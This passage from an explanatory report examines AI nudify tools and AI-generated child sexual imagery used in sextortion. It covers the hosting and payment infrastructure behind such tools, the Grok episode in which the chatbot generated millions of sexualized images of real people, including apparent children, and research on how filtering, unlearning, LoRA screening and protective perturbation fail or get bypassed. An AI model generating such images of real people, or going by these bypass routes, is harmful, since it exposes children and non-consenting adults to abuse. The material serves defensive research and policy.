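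ISD's traffic data give some idea of which refusals would matter. Of visits to the ten busiest sites, 52.5% were direct, typically from a typed address or a bookmark. Another 25% came from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertisements. Removing the advertisements would therefore stop few visits immediately, but it might stop more over time, because someone who discovers a site through an advertisement and returns later counts as a direct visitor.

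Hosting is more concentrated. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and shields sites from attack, served 58% of the 181 sites, and about three quarters relied on either Cloudflare or the hosting company Vercel. ISD doesn't suggest either company knew. There also seem to be fewer operators than sites. Among 28 busy sites it examined closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. An operator who loses one address can send customers to another.

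Payment is harder to trace. ISD found the names or logos of familiar payment companies on dozens of sites, but didn't check whether those payment options worked. When it followed the payment process on the 28 sites, it found card payments that went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank or card company may not recognize what the customer is buying. At least four sites accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site with over a million monthly visitors recruited people to take customers' money through their personal payment accounts, much as sextortionists use money mules.

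### What happened when companies withdrew support

The app stores are the most encouraging example. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. Google and Apple deleted most of them. ISD still found numerous nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches returned none in June. Repeated pressure seems to have removed the apps advertised as nudifiers. It would not have affected face-swap apps with innocent descriptions, which can do much the same thing.

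Advertising rules have worked less well. Meta prohibits advertisements for nudify tools and announced further action against them in June 2025. ISD found that one set of identical advertisements appeared over 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July, and some ran for months. Indicator then counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools on Meta's platforms after September 10. Operators place the advertisements from many near-identical pages, so removing one page has little effect.

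Public appeals to search and payment companies have had no obvious effect on access to nudify tools. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from these tools, and asked payment companies to cut off the sellers. ISD's later searches still returned links to the tools on the first page of Google, Bing and Yahoo. By contrast, all six AI chatbots that ISD tested refused to list such apps, so search companies can evidently recognize these requests.

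Nudify services on Telegram return fastest after being removed. A 2024 *Wired* investigation cited by ISD found that Telegram appeared to remove nudify bots only after journalists alerted it, and that new ones quickly replaced them. Many bots give users a backup in advance. In March 2026, ISD identified at least 36 bots dedicated to making nudes. Nobody seems to have measured how long a typical bot or site stays offline, which would be a better test of enforcement than the number of removals.

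Losing a hosting or infrastructure company can do more damage. In May 2025 a sexual deepfake site with over 650,000 users shut down after a critical service provider withdrew permanently and the site lost data. But that site depended on a large archive and an established community, which are hard to replace, whereas a nudify service mainly needs a model, a web page and a way to take payment. ISD expects operators to move quickly to another provider unless several companies act together.

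Even coordinated action would not affect private installations, which need no advertisements, payment processor or web host. It would mostly stop people who lack the skill or patience to set up a model themselves. That probably includes most teenagers who target a classmate and perhaps many financial sextortionists, though those who make a living from the crime have more reason to look for another tool.

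## Do refusals in hosted image generators hold?

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse requests, inspect the results and close users' accounts. How well this works depends first on how hard the company tries. Around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok made an estimated three million sexualized images in 11 days, thousands of which appeared to show children. Researchers know much less about how often better-guarded services fail, partly because the most relevant test would be a crime.

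### What each safeguard catches and misses

Before training a model, developers can avoid websites that host CSAM, match the remaining pictures against fingerprints of known CSAM, and run a classifier (a program that sorts images or text into categories) to look for material nobody has fingerprinted. These steps will miss some images in a very large dataset. Even a perfectly cleaned dataset may not be enough, because a model can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography, which Kale and colleagues call concept fusion. One remedy is to remove the adult material from the dataset too.

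The experiments tested this with harmless features, training small image models on faces with blond hair and faces with eyeglasses, but never on a face with both. With 750 pictures of eyeglasses, about 0.1% of the generated faces combined the two features. With 1,000 pictures, 1.5% did. That sharp threshold suggests that removing most of a concept from the training data could help. But in a second experiment, which steered a model toward the combination, 64 pictures of eyeglasses were enough to produce it about 9% of the time. These thresholds are unlikely to hold for a commercial generator, which is far larger, but they are a reason to doubt that removing only part of a concept from the training data eliminates an ability altogether.

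The next safeguard screens the text of the request, either through a model trained to refuse or through a classifier placed in front of it. Both can catch a plainly worded request but miss one that looks innocent. Few developers have real examples of offenders' requests to train on, so they mostly have to guess how offenders write.

A text filter doesn't show whose photograph the user has uploaded, so the provider needs to check the photograph as well. Fingerprints will identify known CSAM, but a school photograph is legal and won't match any of them. A classifier can estimate the person's age, but it will probably do worst with older teenagers, and most reported victims of financial sextortion are boys aged 14 to 17. The provider also has to judge the text and the photograph together. Mai and colleagues describe a benchmark for video models built from pairs of text and images that are harmless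 separately but likely to produce a harmful result together.

A classifier that checks the finished image does not depend on how the prompt was worded. It still has to estimate age and distinguish abuse from, for example, a medical image of a child. By the time it runs, any illegal image already exists, if only briefly and on the provider's server. Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop checks that work before the model finishes the image.

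A provider can avoid having to estimate age by refusing to undress or sexualize any real person in an uploaded photograph. This rule protects a 17-year-old whom an age classifier would misclassify as 20. It also blocks some lawful edits, such as showing an adult how swimwear would look on them, and it works only if the provider applies it in every version of the product.

Finally, the provider can suspend the account and report the user. Neither step stops an image that has already got through, and a suspended user may open another account. But suspension limits how often one person can try, and a report can bring in the police. NCMEC received 30,000 reports of attempted generation in 2025, so some companies do detect and report these attempts.

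### Two worked examples

A blackmailer needs only one image, so suspending accounts matters even when the filter is good. Suppose a filter stops 99% of abusive attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance drops to about 5%. The filter rate and attempt counts here are invented for illustration.

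Real attempts aren't independent. A filter may refuse the same request every time, in which case repeating it achieves nothing. But a user may also learn from each refusal, making later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

For the second example, suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are abusive, or 1 in 100,000. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 99 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in a hundred is correct.

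How much these false alerts matter depends on what the provider does with them. If it only refuses the request, one harmless request in a thousand fails, which most users would tolerate. If it closed accounts or reported people to NCMEC on the same evidence, it would accuse about a hundred innocent users for every guilty one. A provider can refuse requests on weak evidence but should have much stronger evidence before it accuses anyone. A second check that kept 99% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones would leave about 98 true and 100 false, provided the two checks made unrelated mistakes. Human reviewers could sort those 200, though the work would be hard on them.

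### What Grok allowed

Grok works inside X, Musk's social network, and also has its own app and website. According to TechSpot, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed for sexual content in August 2025. In December it gave all users image generation and editing, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). X users could then use one click and a few words to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and the result appeared on X.

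Use of Grok's image feature jumped on December 29, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing. Users had Grok put real people in bikinis, in transparent clothing and in sexual positions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that someone turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. By January 3, the Grok account on X had admitted "lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026).

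### How many images Grok made

The most cited estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's feature produced from December 29 to January 8. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as photorealistic sexualized images of people, which scales up to an estimated 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. Researchers reviewed possible images of children by hand and counted 101 in which the person was clearly under 18, which scales up to an estimated 23,000.

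The second figure, 23,000, rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It also leaves out teenagers who could pass for adults. The Center's definition is otherwise broad and includes anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Its researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. The figure is therefore not a count of CSAM, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats it as one. Only some of the pictures would be illegal in many countries.

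The Center didn't see the users' requests or the original photographs, so some of the 3 million images may show people who don't exist, who agreed to the edit, or whose original picture was already sexualized.

Other counts broadly agree once their different definitions are considered. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The estimate covered nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1. The study found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which works out to about 43% of all the images.

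The detection company Copyleaks found a much lower figure, roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on December 31, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this figure conservative. It counted only the images it judged nonconsensual in the stream it was watching, so its figure doesn't contradict the Center's 190.

Sexualized images that appeared to show children made up about 0.5% of Grok's output. That is 500 times the rate in the second worked example, where abuse is so rare that the detector produces many false alarms. At Grok's rate, about five in six of the same hypothetical detector's flags would be correct, and abuse on this scale should have been easy to notice.

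None of these studies measured blackmail. A sextortionist would have little reason to make a threatening image in a public post on X, and a bikini picture is a weaker threat than a nude. The private versions of Grok would be more useful to him. Indicator notes that the IWF found people had used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

### What xAI changed

On January 9, X limited the image feature to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but *Futurism* points out that subscribers could still use it to undress people. *Wired* found that the web version still produced graphic sexual images for free, including some of apparent children.

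The more important change came on January 14, when X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. This rule doesn't depend on guessing anyone's age. X announced it within about two weeks of the surge, which suggests that it could have launched the feature with the same rule.

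Removing the existing images went more slowly. On January 15, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X. Engadget adds that anyone with an image's direct address could still view it after the post was deleted.

Evidence about how well the new limits work is thin. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform in June. This is a clear failure of moderation but weaker evidence about refusals, because a site can host old images after its model has stopped making new ones. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, planned a more direct test for February and March, in which its researchers would use Grok on X through their own accounts and devices. Its October update on the case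 gives no results from that test.

### Where the investigations stand

The European Union's case concerns X's preparations rather than individual images. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced on January 26 that it would examine whether X had done so before deploying Grok's functions. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. As of December 3, 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision.

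Ofcom opened its own case on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which covers search services, pornography providers and services where users interact. As Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains, the Act doesn't cover an illegal image that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange. Ofcom can therefore investigate what Grok posted on X but not the standalone service, which a blackmailer would have more reason to use. Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation in February that covers both X and xAI, according to Figueiredo (2026).

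On October 14, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Governments elsewhere moved faster, at least at first. Indonesia and Malaysia had banned Grok by late January, while France, Germany and Australia were investigating (Politis, *'X' Rated*). California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 (CBS News, *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*, 2026).

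Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23 under consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to win users. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends their accounts and notifies the police.

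No court has tested either account yet, but the company's explanation fits the estimates poorly. If about two thirds of the images from a one-click feature were sexualized, most users making them can't have needed to find a hidden weakness. The explanation fits the most extreme images better, because those may have taken some effort to get.

### How other providers compare

Mainstream services other than Grok have also failed, but nobody outside OpenAI or Google can produce a count like the Center's for ChatGPT or Gemini, because the images those services make don't appear in a public feed. Grok's numbers are the largest on record partly because outsiders could count its images. They don't measure how often other providers' filters fail per attempt.

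Companies' published documents don't fill this gap. Kale and colleagues looked for public model cards, which describe how a developer built and tested a model, for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a card, and five, including Grok Imagine and Midjourney, did not. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models had sections on child safety and CSAM. The card for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, covered explicit content in general but not children, and the cards for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no tests in any of these areas.

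A company may have good safeguards that it doesn't describe, perhaps because the details could help offenders choose a weak service. A card can also describe a safeguard that works badly. So although the audit is good evidence that the public can't compare providers, it is only weak evidence about which one is safest.

Direct tests are more informative. In the test of 155 face-swap apps, about 30% had a guardrail that led to refusals. But that test didn't involve persistent users like those in the first worked example.

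### Why outsiders can hardly test these safeguards

The obvious way to find out whether a generator will make CSAM is to ask it for some. In the United States, deliberately generating CSAM is a crime even when the purpose is to test a safeguard. Kale and colleagues summarize what different groups may do, mainly under US law:

| Group | Access CSAM | Use fingerprints of known CSAM | Train a model on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
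|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in narrow cases | Yes | Only in narrow cases | No |
| Hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The restriction applies to the companies as well as their critics. Some developers report testing with substitutes, and others avoid the subject entirely. Hotline staff know the material best but aren't allowed to try to produce it with a model. Police are allowed to, but often lack the money or technical skill.

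In a July 2026 position paper, Kale and colleagues argue that child protection needs new AI safety methods. Researchers ordinarily collect examples of a harm, provoke the model into producing it, measure how often that happens and publish the results. With CSAM, the law and the welfare of researchers and victims rule out most of this. Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems, including how to detect abusive requests without real examples and how to assess a model without generating anything illegal.

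One objection to developing new methods is that companies only need to apply existing ones more consistently. The Grok case largely supports this objection. A few staff members could have discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs by testing it on pictures of themselves, without generating CSAM. The argument for new methods is stronger for a provider that already blocks such edits to photos of adults and wants to know whether some rarer kind of request still produces a sexual image of a child.

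For now, researchers test with substitutes. They may use adult nudity or harmless pictures of children in place of CSAM, consenting adults in place of victims, or eyeglasses in place of nudity. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real cases, because a model may represent the real material differently and offenders may behave differently from testers.

Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the images users have already made, as the Center did, because they then generate nothing themselves. This method works only for public images, and the platform can obstruct it. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the group AlgorithmWatch into sexualized images on the platform.

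Section 111 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a defense for organizations that the government authorizes to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or NCII. According to Mai and colleagues, the defense was law but not yet in operation as of November 2026. They suggest that authorized testers repeat the substitute experiments with real material to show which substitutes other researchers can trust. Authorized tests would be most useful before a product's release, when the developer can still change the model and it has not yet harmed a child.

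The United States has no comparable exemption. Kale and colleagues outline one that would let vetted institutions evaluate models for CSAM under secure and narrowly defined conditions, and they acknowledge that it would need strict rules against leaks and misuse. They also want the government to fund bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create public benchmarks for safety tools, and to require developers to disclose whether they filtered CSAM from their training data. Once the British defense is operating, an authorized tester in Britain could run checks on an American company's model that the company can't lawfully run in the United States.

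## What can be done about models anyone can download?

A company can enforce refusals only while it runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the software that runs it, and can leave out the filters that check requests and finished images, since these are usually separate programs. Some developers also train the model to avoid certain content, but further training can undo this, and Kale and colleagues describe such changes as easily reversed. The developer has no user account to suspend and cannot recall downloaded copies.

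Any defense therefore has to act at a point the user doesn't control. The developer decides what goes into the model before release, hosting sites decide which files they distribute, and a family can in principle alter a photograph before posting it.

### The CSAM in LAION-5B

Before release, a developer can keep harmful pictures out of the training data. Until late 2023, according to Fortune (2023), researchers thought that image models could produce abuse imagery only through concept fusion, which combines adult pornography with harmless pictures of children. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organizations had validated 1,008.

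LAION-5B is an index of links and captions and contains no images. It has more than 5.85 billion entries, so the suspected instances made up about one in 1.8 million. LAION, the research group that compiled it, ran its own filters for illegal content before publishing it, but a few thousand pictures can easily get through a filter at that scale.

LAION took the dataset offline. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION deleted more than 2,000 links in August 2024. That month LAION also released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, which it describes as the first dataset of its kind to be thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM (LAION, 2024). The IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group helped clean it.

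The new version of the dataset helps anyone who trains a model from now on, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old one, which people can still run. Removing CSAM also doesn't prevent concept fusion.

### Filtering out sexual images or children

To prevent concept fusion, a developer has to remove one of the two ingredients from the training data. Sexual images are the more obvious choice, but "sexually explicit" is hard to define and therefore hard to filter for. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that a classifier scored as likely to be sexual, but researchers later found that the model could still generate explicit pictures.

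The other choice is to remove images of children from the training data. Thorn and other child-safety groups recommend this for any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether it works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

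Researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the pictures with children in one dataset, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In a dataset of billions of pictures, missing 6% of those with children would leave millions undetected.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They couldn't test for CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a substitute and asked people to judge whether each generated image showed one. With the filtered models, 9 to 12 requests gave a 95% chance of at least one success, so roughly one request in four worked. Filtering this leaky would be weak protection even on a hosted service, and someone running the model on a home computer can make unlimited attempts.

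Further training removed most of the limited protection from filtering. After the researchers trained the filtered models a little more on ordinary pictures of children, one model needed only one more request than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra requests.

Filtering had a larger effect on how old the children looked. They appeared to be about 15 on average in images from the filtered models, compared with 7 or 8 in images from the unfiltered ones. This might make a model less useful to some people who want CSAM, but it helps little against financial sextortion, because the reported victims are mostly teenagers of about that age.

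A better detector wouldn't solve the problem for open models. To imitate a perfect filter on training data, Creţu and colleagues chose a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing version of Stable Diffusion was trained. They couldn't get the model to draw the character by describing it, but after further training on pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images.

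Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer "no protection to open-weight models". This is slightly too strong for users who never retrain a model, since the filtered models did take more attempts. But one person with the skill to retrain a model can share the result as a LoRA, and everyone else only has to download it. Creţu and colleagues suggest that restoring a missing ability to an open model should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch, a standard that current filters are nowhere near meeting.

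The experiment used small models and a harmless substitute, so the exact numbers won't apply to a commercial generator. The researchers expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because it would miss more pictures of children. Filtering also made one model worse at drawing playgrounds and made both models draw mothers as older.

Removing images of children from training data may do little against sextortion for another reason. Creţu and colleagues tested models that make a picture from a written description, whereas a nudify tool usually keeps the face from a real photograph and redraws the body. Such a tool may not need images of children in its training data. If so, removing sexual images would do more against sextortion, although Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that this is hard to do thoroughly.

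### Deleting a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a concept from an existing model. In concept unlearning, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until the model behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the concept. Because the change is inside the model, a user can't just delete it as they could a separate filter.

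However, further training by a user can bring the concept back. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites numerous studies that found weaknesses in unlearning as a safeguard for open models. Mai and colleagues add that nudity can reappear in image editing after developers thought they had removed it. Nudify services edit images, so a developer who tests only pictures made from text could wrongly conclude that the removal had worked.

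Unlearning is more useful when the company keeps control of the model. Civitai uses a form of it in its own online image generator, where users can't retrain the model. This doesn't affect the files that people upload to the site for others to download.

A more ambitious idea is to build a model that loses its general abilities when someone trains it for a prohibited purpose. Researchers have demonstrated versions of this, but Kale and colleagues point out that the methods often require the developer to train on the task they want to block, which is illegal for CSAM. They also note that there is little work on blocking LoRAs, or on blocking the combination of children and sexual content while allowing users to train on either alone.

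### Screening a file without making an image

Sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face can refuse to distribute a harmful LoRA, but first they have to recognize it. The uploader writes the description, which may be false or missing. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) found detailed training records for only about a fifth of 63,288 image LoRAs. A site that tests a suspect LoRA by generating images with it will produce CSAM if the suspicion is correct.

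Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way around this called Gaussian probing. It takes advantage of how most image generators work. They start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps until a picture remains, usually with a written request to guide them. Gaussian probing runs those steps without a request and never turns the result into a picture:

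1. The screener loads the LoRA into the model it was made for.
2. The screener feeds in random noise, drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution that gives the method its name.
3. As the model works on the noise, the screener records its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, at a few chosen layers.
4. The screener averages these records over all the steps and over many samples of noise. With m samples, T steps and a record Hₜ(νⱼ) for sample j at step t, the LoRA's profile is Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ).
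5. A classifier, which has learned from the profiles of LoRAs whose content is already known, sorts the new profile as ordinary, adult sexual or CSAM.

The method assumes that a LoRA made for one kind of picture will push the model's activations in a consistent direction, whatever the input. On Civitai, adult LoRAs tend to change the model more than ordinary ones do, so a classifier could do well by measuring only the size of the change. To test for this, the researchers removed the differences in size. A simpler classifier that used the files' raw numbers then got noticeably worse, but Gaussian probing did not.

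The main test used about 1,000 ordinary and adult LoRAs from Civitai, along with 126 LoRAs specialized for CSAM, which stayed with organizations authorized to hold them. Of these 126, 18 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Gaussian probing identified all of them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 4% for FLUX. It also flagged a few percent of the adult LoRAs, but some of those may have been trained on CSAM.

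This is the best result so far for any defense in this area, and, unusually, it comes from real CSAM models rather than substitutes. But the samples are small. A classifier that missed 15% of CSAM LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would still have about a 5% chance of catching 18 out of 18. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results don't show near-perfect detection in actual use. They tested only one way of disguising a file and studied only LoRAs, not complete models.

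False alarms would also be a burden. If a site screened 100,000 harmless LoRAs in a month, a 1% error rate would flag 1,000 of them. In the United States, only the police could lawfully check a flagged file by generating an image, so the site would have to rely on other evidence, such as the description and the uploader's other files, or hold back every flagged file and accept that some innocent users will complain. Holding files back is reasonable, just as a hosted service can refuse a request on weak evidence.

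Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have a method that needs less computing power. It doesn't run the model, so it works on an ordinary computer. A LoRA adds a matrix, a grid of numbers, to each layer it modifies. The researchers calculate the direction in which that matrix changes the layer's output most strongly (its leading left singular vector), join the directions from many layers, and give the result to a classifier.

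The researchers tested the classifier only on harmless LoRAs they had trained themselves. In one test, it had to tell whether a LoRA's training pictures showed the faces of children, youths or adults. It scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same files. Gaussian probing was slightly better at sorting LoRAs into seven broad subjects, and combining the two methods worked best. The classifier also did fairly well on LoRAs built to hide their subject in ordinary use.

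Many LoRAs that depict children are innocent, and nobody has yet shown that this method can recognize the ones that combine children with sexual content. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade it, and withheld the details. An organization authorized to test on real material could run both methods on the same CSAM LoRAs to find out whether the one that needs fewer resources is good enough for a first check.

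Either method would do more against CSAM made for its own sake than against sextortion. A blackmailer can undress a photograph of a 15-year-old with a tool built for adult nudity, which a CSAM screen isn't designed to flag. Mai and colleagues note that somebody can also combine files that are each harmless alone. To reach the models behind nudify services, a site would have to screen for the ability to undress people of any age, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to distinguish that from ordinary image editing.

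### Removing a model of a particular person

Once a site has identified a harmful model, it needs to recognize other copies. Sites can recognize copies of an image by its perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Researchers are trying to develop a similar fingerprint for models, a summary that would stay recognizable after someone modifies the model. A fingerprint could also link a harmful model to the one it came from, so that a site could remove the source.

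These fingerprints aren't ready for that use. According to Mai and colleagues, other researchers have shown that an early approach for image generators was unreliable and easy to get around. Newer approaches compare the models' outputs and internal activations, but nobody has tested them at scale. For now, a site can reliably block only exact copies of a file.

Victims may also struggle to confirm what a model was made for. Suppose a girl finds a model on a hosting site with her name in the description and suspects that someone made it to create nudes of her. The site could check by generating pictures and comparing them with her photograph, but this might create the images she fears. It may be possible to compare her photograph directly with the model's parameters instead, since one team partly reconstructed a person's training pictures from a LoRA alone. No site seems to have a working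 version of this check, and there is no established way to remove every copy of a model once it has spread.

A site that hosts models could remove any model of an identifiable private person when that person, or a child's parent, asks, whether or not the model can produce nudes. The site would then only need to establish whom the model depicts, which its name, description or sample pictures will often show. Some requests would be mistaken or malicious, but the uploader could appeal, and removing such a model seldom harms anyone else.

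This would mostly help people whose abuser knows them, and survivors of earlier abuse whose images offenders use to train new models. It would rarely help victims of financial sextortion, because those offenders have little use for a model of one person.

### Altering the photograph before posting it

Protective perturbation is an attempt to defend the photograph itself. Before posting a picture, its owner runs a program that makes small changes to the pixels. The changes are barely visible, if at all, but are meant to make any later edit by an image model fail.

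*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) was the first test of such programs against nudification. Earlier tests mostly involved harmless edits, such as putting a person in front of a new background. A nudify tool instead redraws the body and leaves the face and background alone.

The researchers generated pictures of 648 fictional clothed adults and protected the pictures with four programs. PhotoGuard interferes with the step in which the model converts a photograph into its internal code. DiffusionGuard targets the first step of noise removal. AdvPaint disrupts the mechanism that connects parts of the picture with each other and with the written request. DiffVax uses a separate network trained to produce protective noise quickly. The researchers then used one open-weight model, the editing version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, to try to undress the people in the pictures.

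They measured how sexualized, how natural and how recognizable each result was. Their main score measures only sexualization, combining a detector for nude body parts with an estimate of how much skin is visible. It runs from 0 (fully sexualized) to 1 (no nudity found). Each protection program is built on an assumption about which area of the picture an attacker will edit, so the researchers also tested the programs when that assumption was wrong. The table gives the scores for the versions designed to protect the body.

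| Protection | Edited area exactly as assumed | Slightly larger | Much larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0.146 | 0.110 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.174 | 0.124 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.206 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 | 0.283 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 | 0.103 |

Only AdvPaint worked well, and only when the edited area matched the one it was set up to protect. In the same condition, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored worse than no protection, while DiffVax did somewhat better but left obvious noise on the photograph. When the edited area was much larger, AdvPaint still did better than no protection but lost most of its benefit. An attacker can cause this unintentionally, because common editing software enlarges the area by default to make the result look smoother.

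Even these scores may overstate how well the programs work. The protective noise sometimes caused the nudity detectors to miss nudity. Qiwei and colleagues also expect the programs to do worse against other models, because the test used the one model that all four were built to resist.

The study also casts doubt on earlier claims of success. Developers of these programs usually measure how much an edit of the protected image differs, pixel by pixel, from an edit of the unprotected one. But a program can change the colors and background a great deal and still leave a convincing nude. Qiwei and colleagues found almost no correlation between two such measures and whether the edit produced nudity.

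A parent can't rely on any of these programs, because the parent doesn't know which model a blackmailer will use or which part of a picture it will edit. The programs also can't protect pictures that are already online or that friends and schools post. The benchmark rightly contains no children, but there is no reason to think the programs would protect them better than adults. A parent who trusted these programs might also post more pictures. Keeping accounts private and posting fewer clear photographs are simpler precautions that don't depend on the blackmailer's software.

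### How much harm does another open model add?

If safeguards on open models are this weak, developers could stop releasing the models. The main argument against this is that most people use them for lawful purposes. The models are cheap to adapt, hobbyists and artists can train them for styles that no company offers, and people can edit private pictures without sending them to anyone. Open models also matter for research on defenses. All four technical studies in this section depended on them, and outsiders couldn't have examined the inside of a commercial hosted model in the same way.

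Defenders of open release also argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues set out a framework for measuring marginal risk in 2024. Kale and colleagues cite that framework to support their claim that AI-generated CSAM poses an "immediate, quantifiable marginal risk". Mai and colleagues are more cautious about measuring it, because researchers can't run a controlled trial in which some people try to commit the crime with a new model and others try without it.

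Much of the disagreement over the risk from open image models depends on the baseline. The added risk is clearly large compared with a world without any open models, where hosted services could have refused requests and older photo software took skill. As of late 2026, though, another still-image model probably adds little to financial sextortion, because the models already in circulation can make a believable fake. A careful filter in a new model likewise does little to stop someone who can keep using an old one.

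However, a new release can matter if it makes something much easier or newly possible. A likely example is the open-weight video model that apparently produced most of the sexual videos in Cui and colleagues' forum data. Without it, some of its users would presumably have found another tool, but it is unlikely that all would have done as well. Judging each release only against the last one can also miss a large change over several years, because each step may look small.

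The comparison is simpler for a LoRA, because the model it modifies can serve as the baseline. Mai and colleagues mention a proposal to base the legal liability of anyone who adapts a model on whether they added a harmful ability the original lacked. This would put more responsibility on someone who turns a general model into a nudify tool, and less on the general model's developer.

Before releasing a complete model, a developer could test whether it can be used to undress a person in a photograph more easily than existing open models can. The test could use pictures of synthetic adults, as Qiwei and colleagues did. If the new model were clearly better at this, the developer could offer it only as a hosted service until it had found a remedy. The developer has to decide before publishing the weights, because it can't get them back afterwards.

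## Does marking generated images help?

A provenance mark in an image records that AI generated it and usually which tool was used. It doesn't stop anyone from making the image. Marks can help police and hotlines sort cases and trace some fakes to their source. They probably do little for most victims of sextortion, because nudify services have no reason to add them and a fake can humiliate a child even when everybody knows it is fake.

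### Signed metadata

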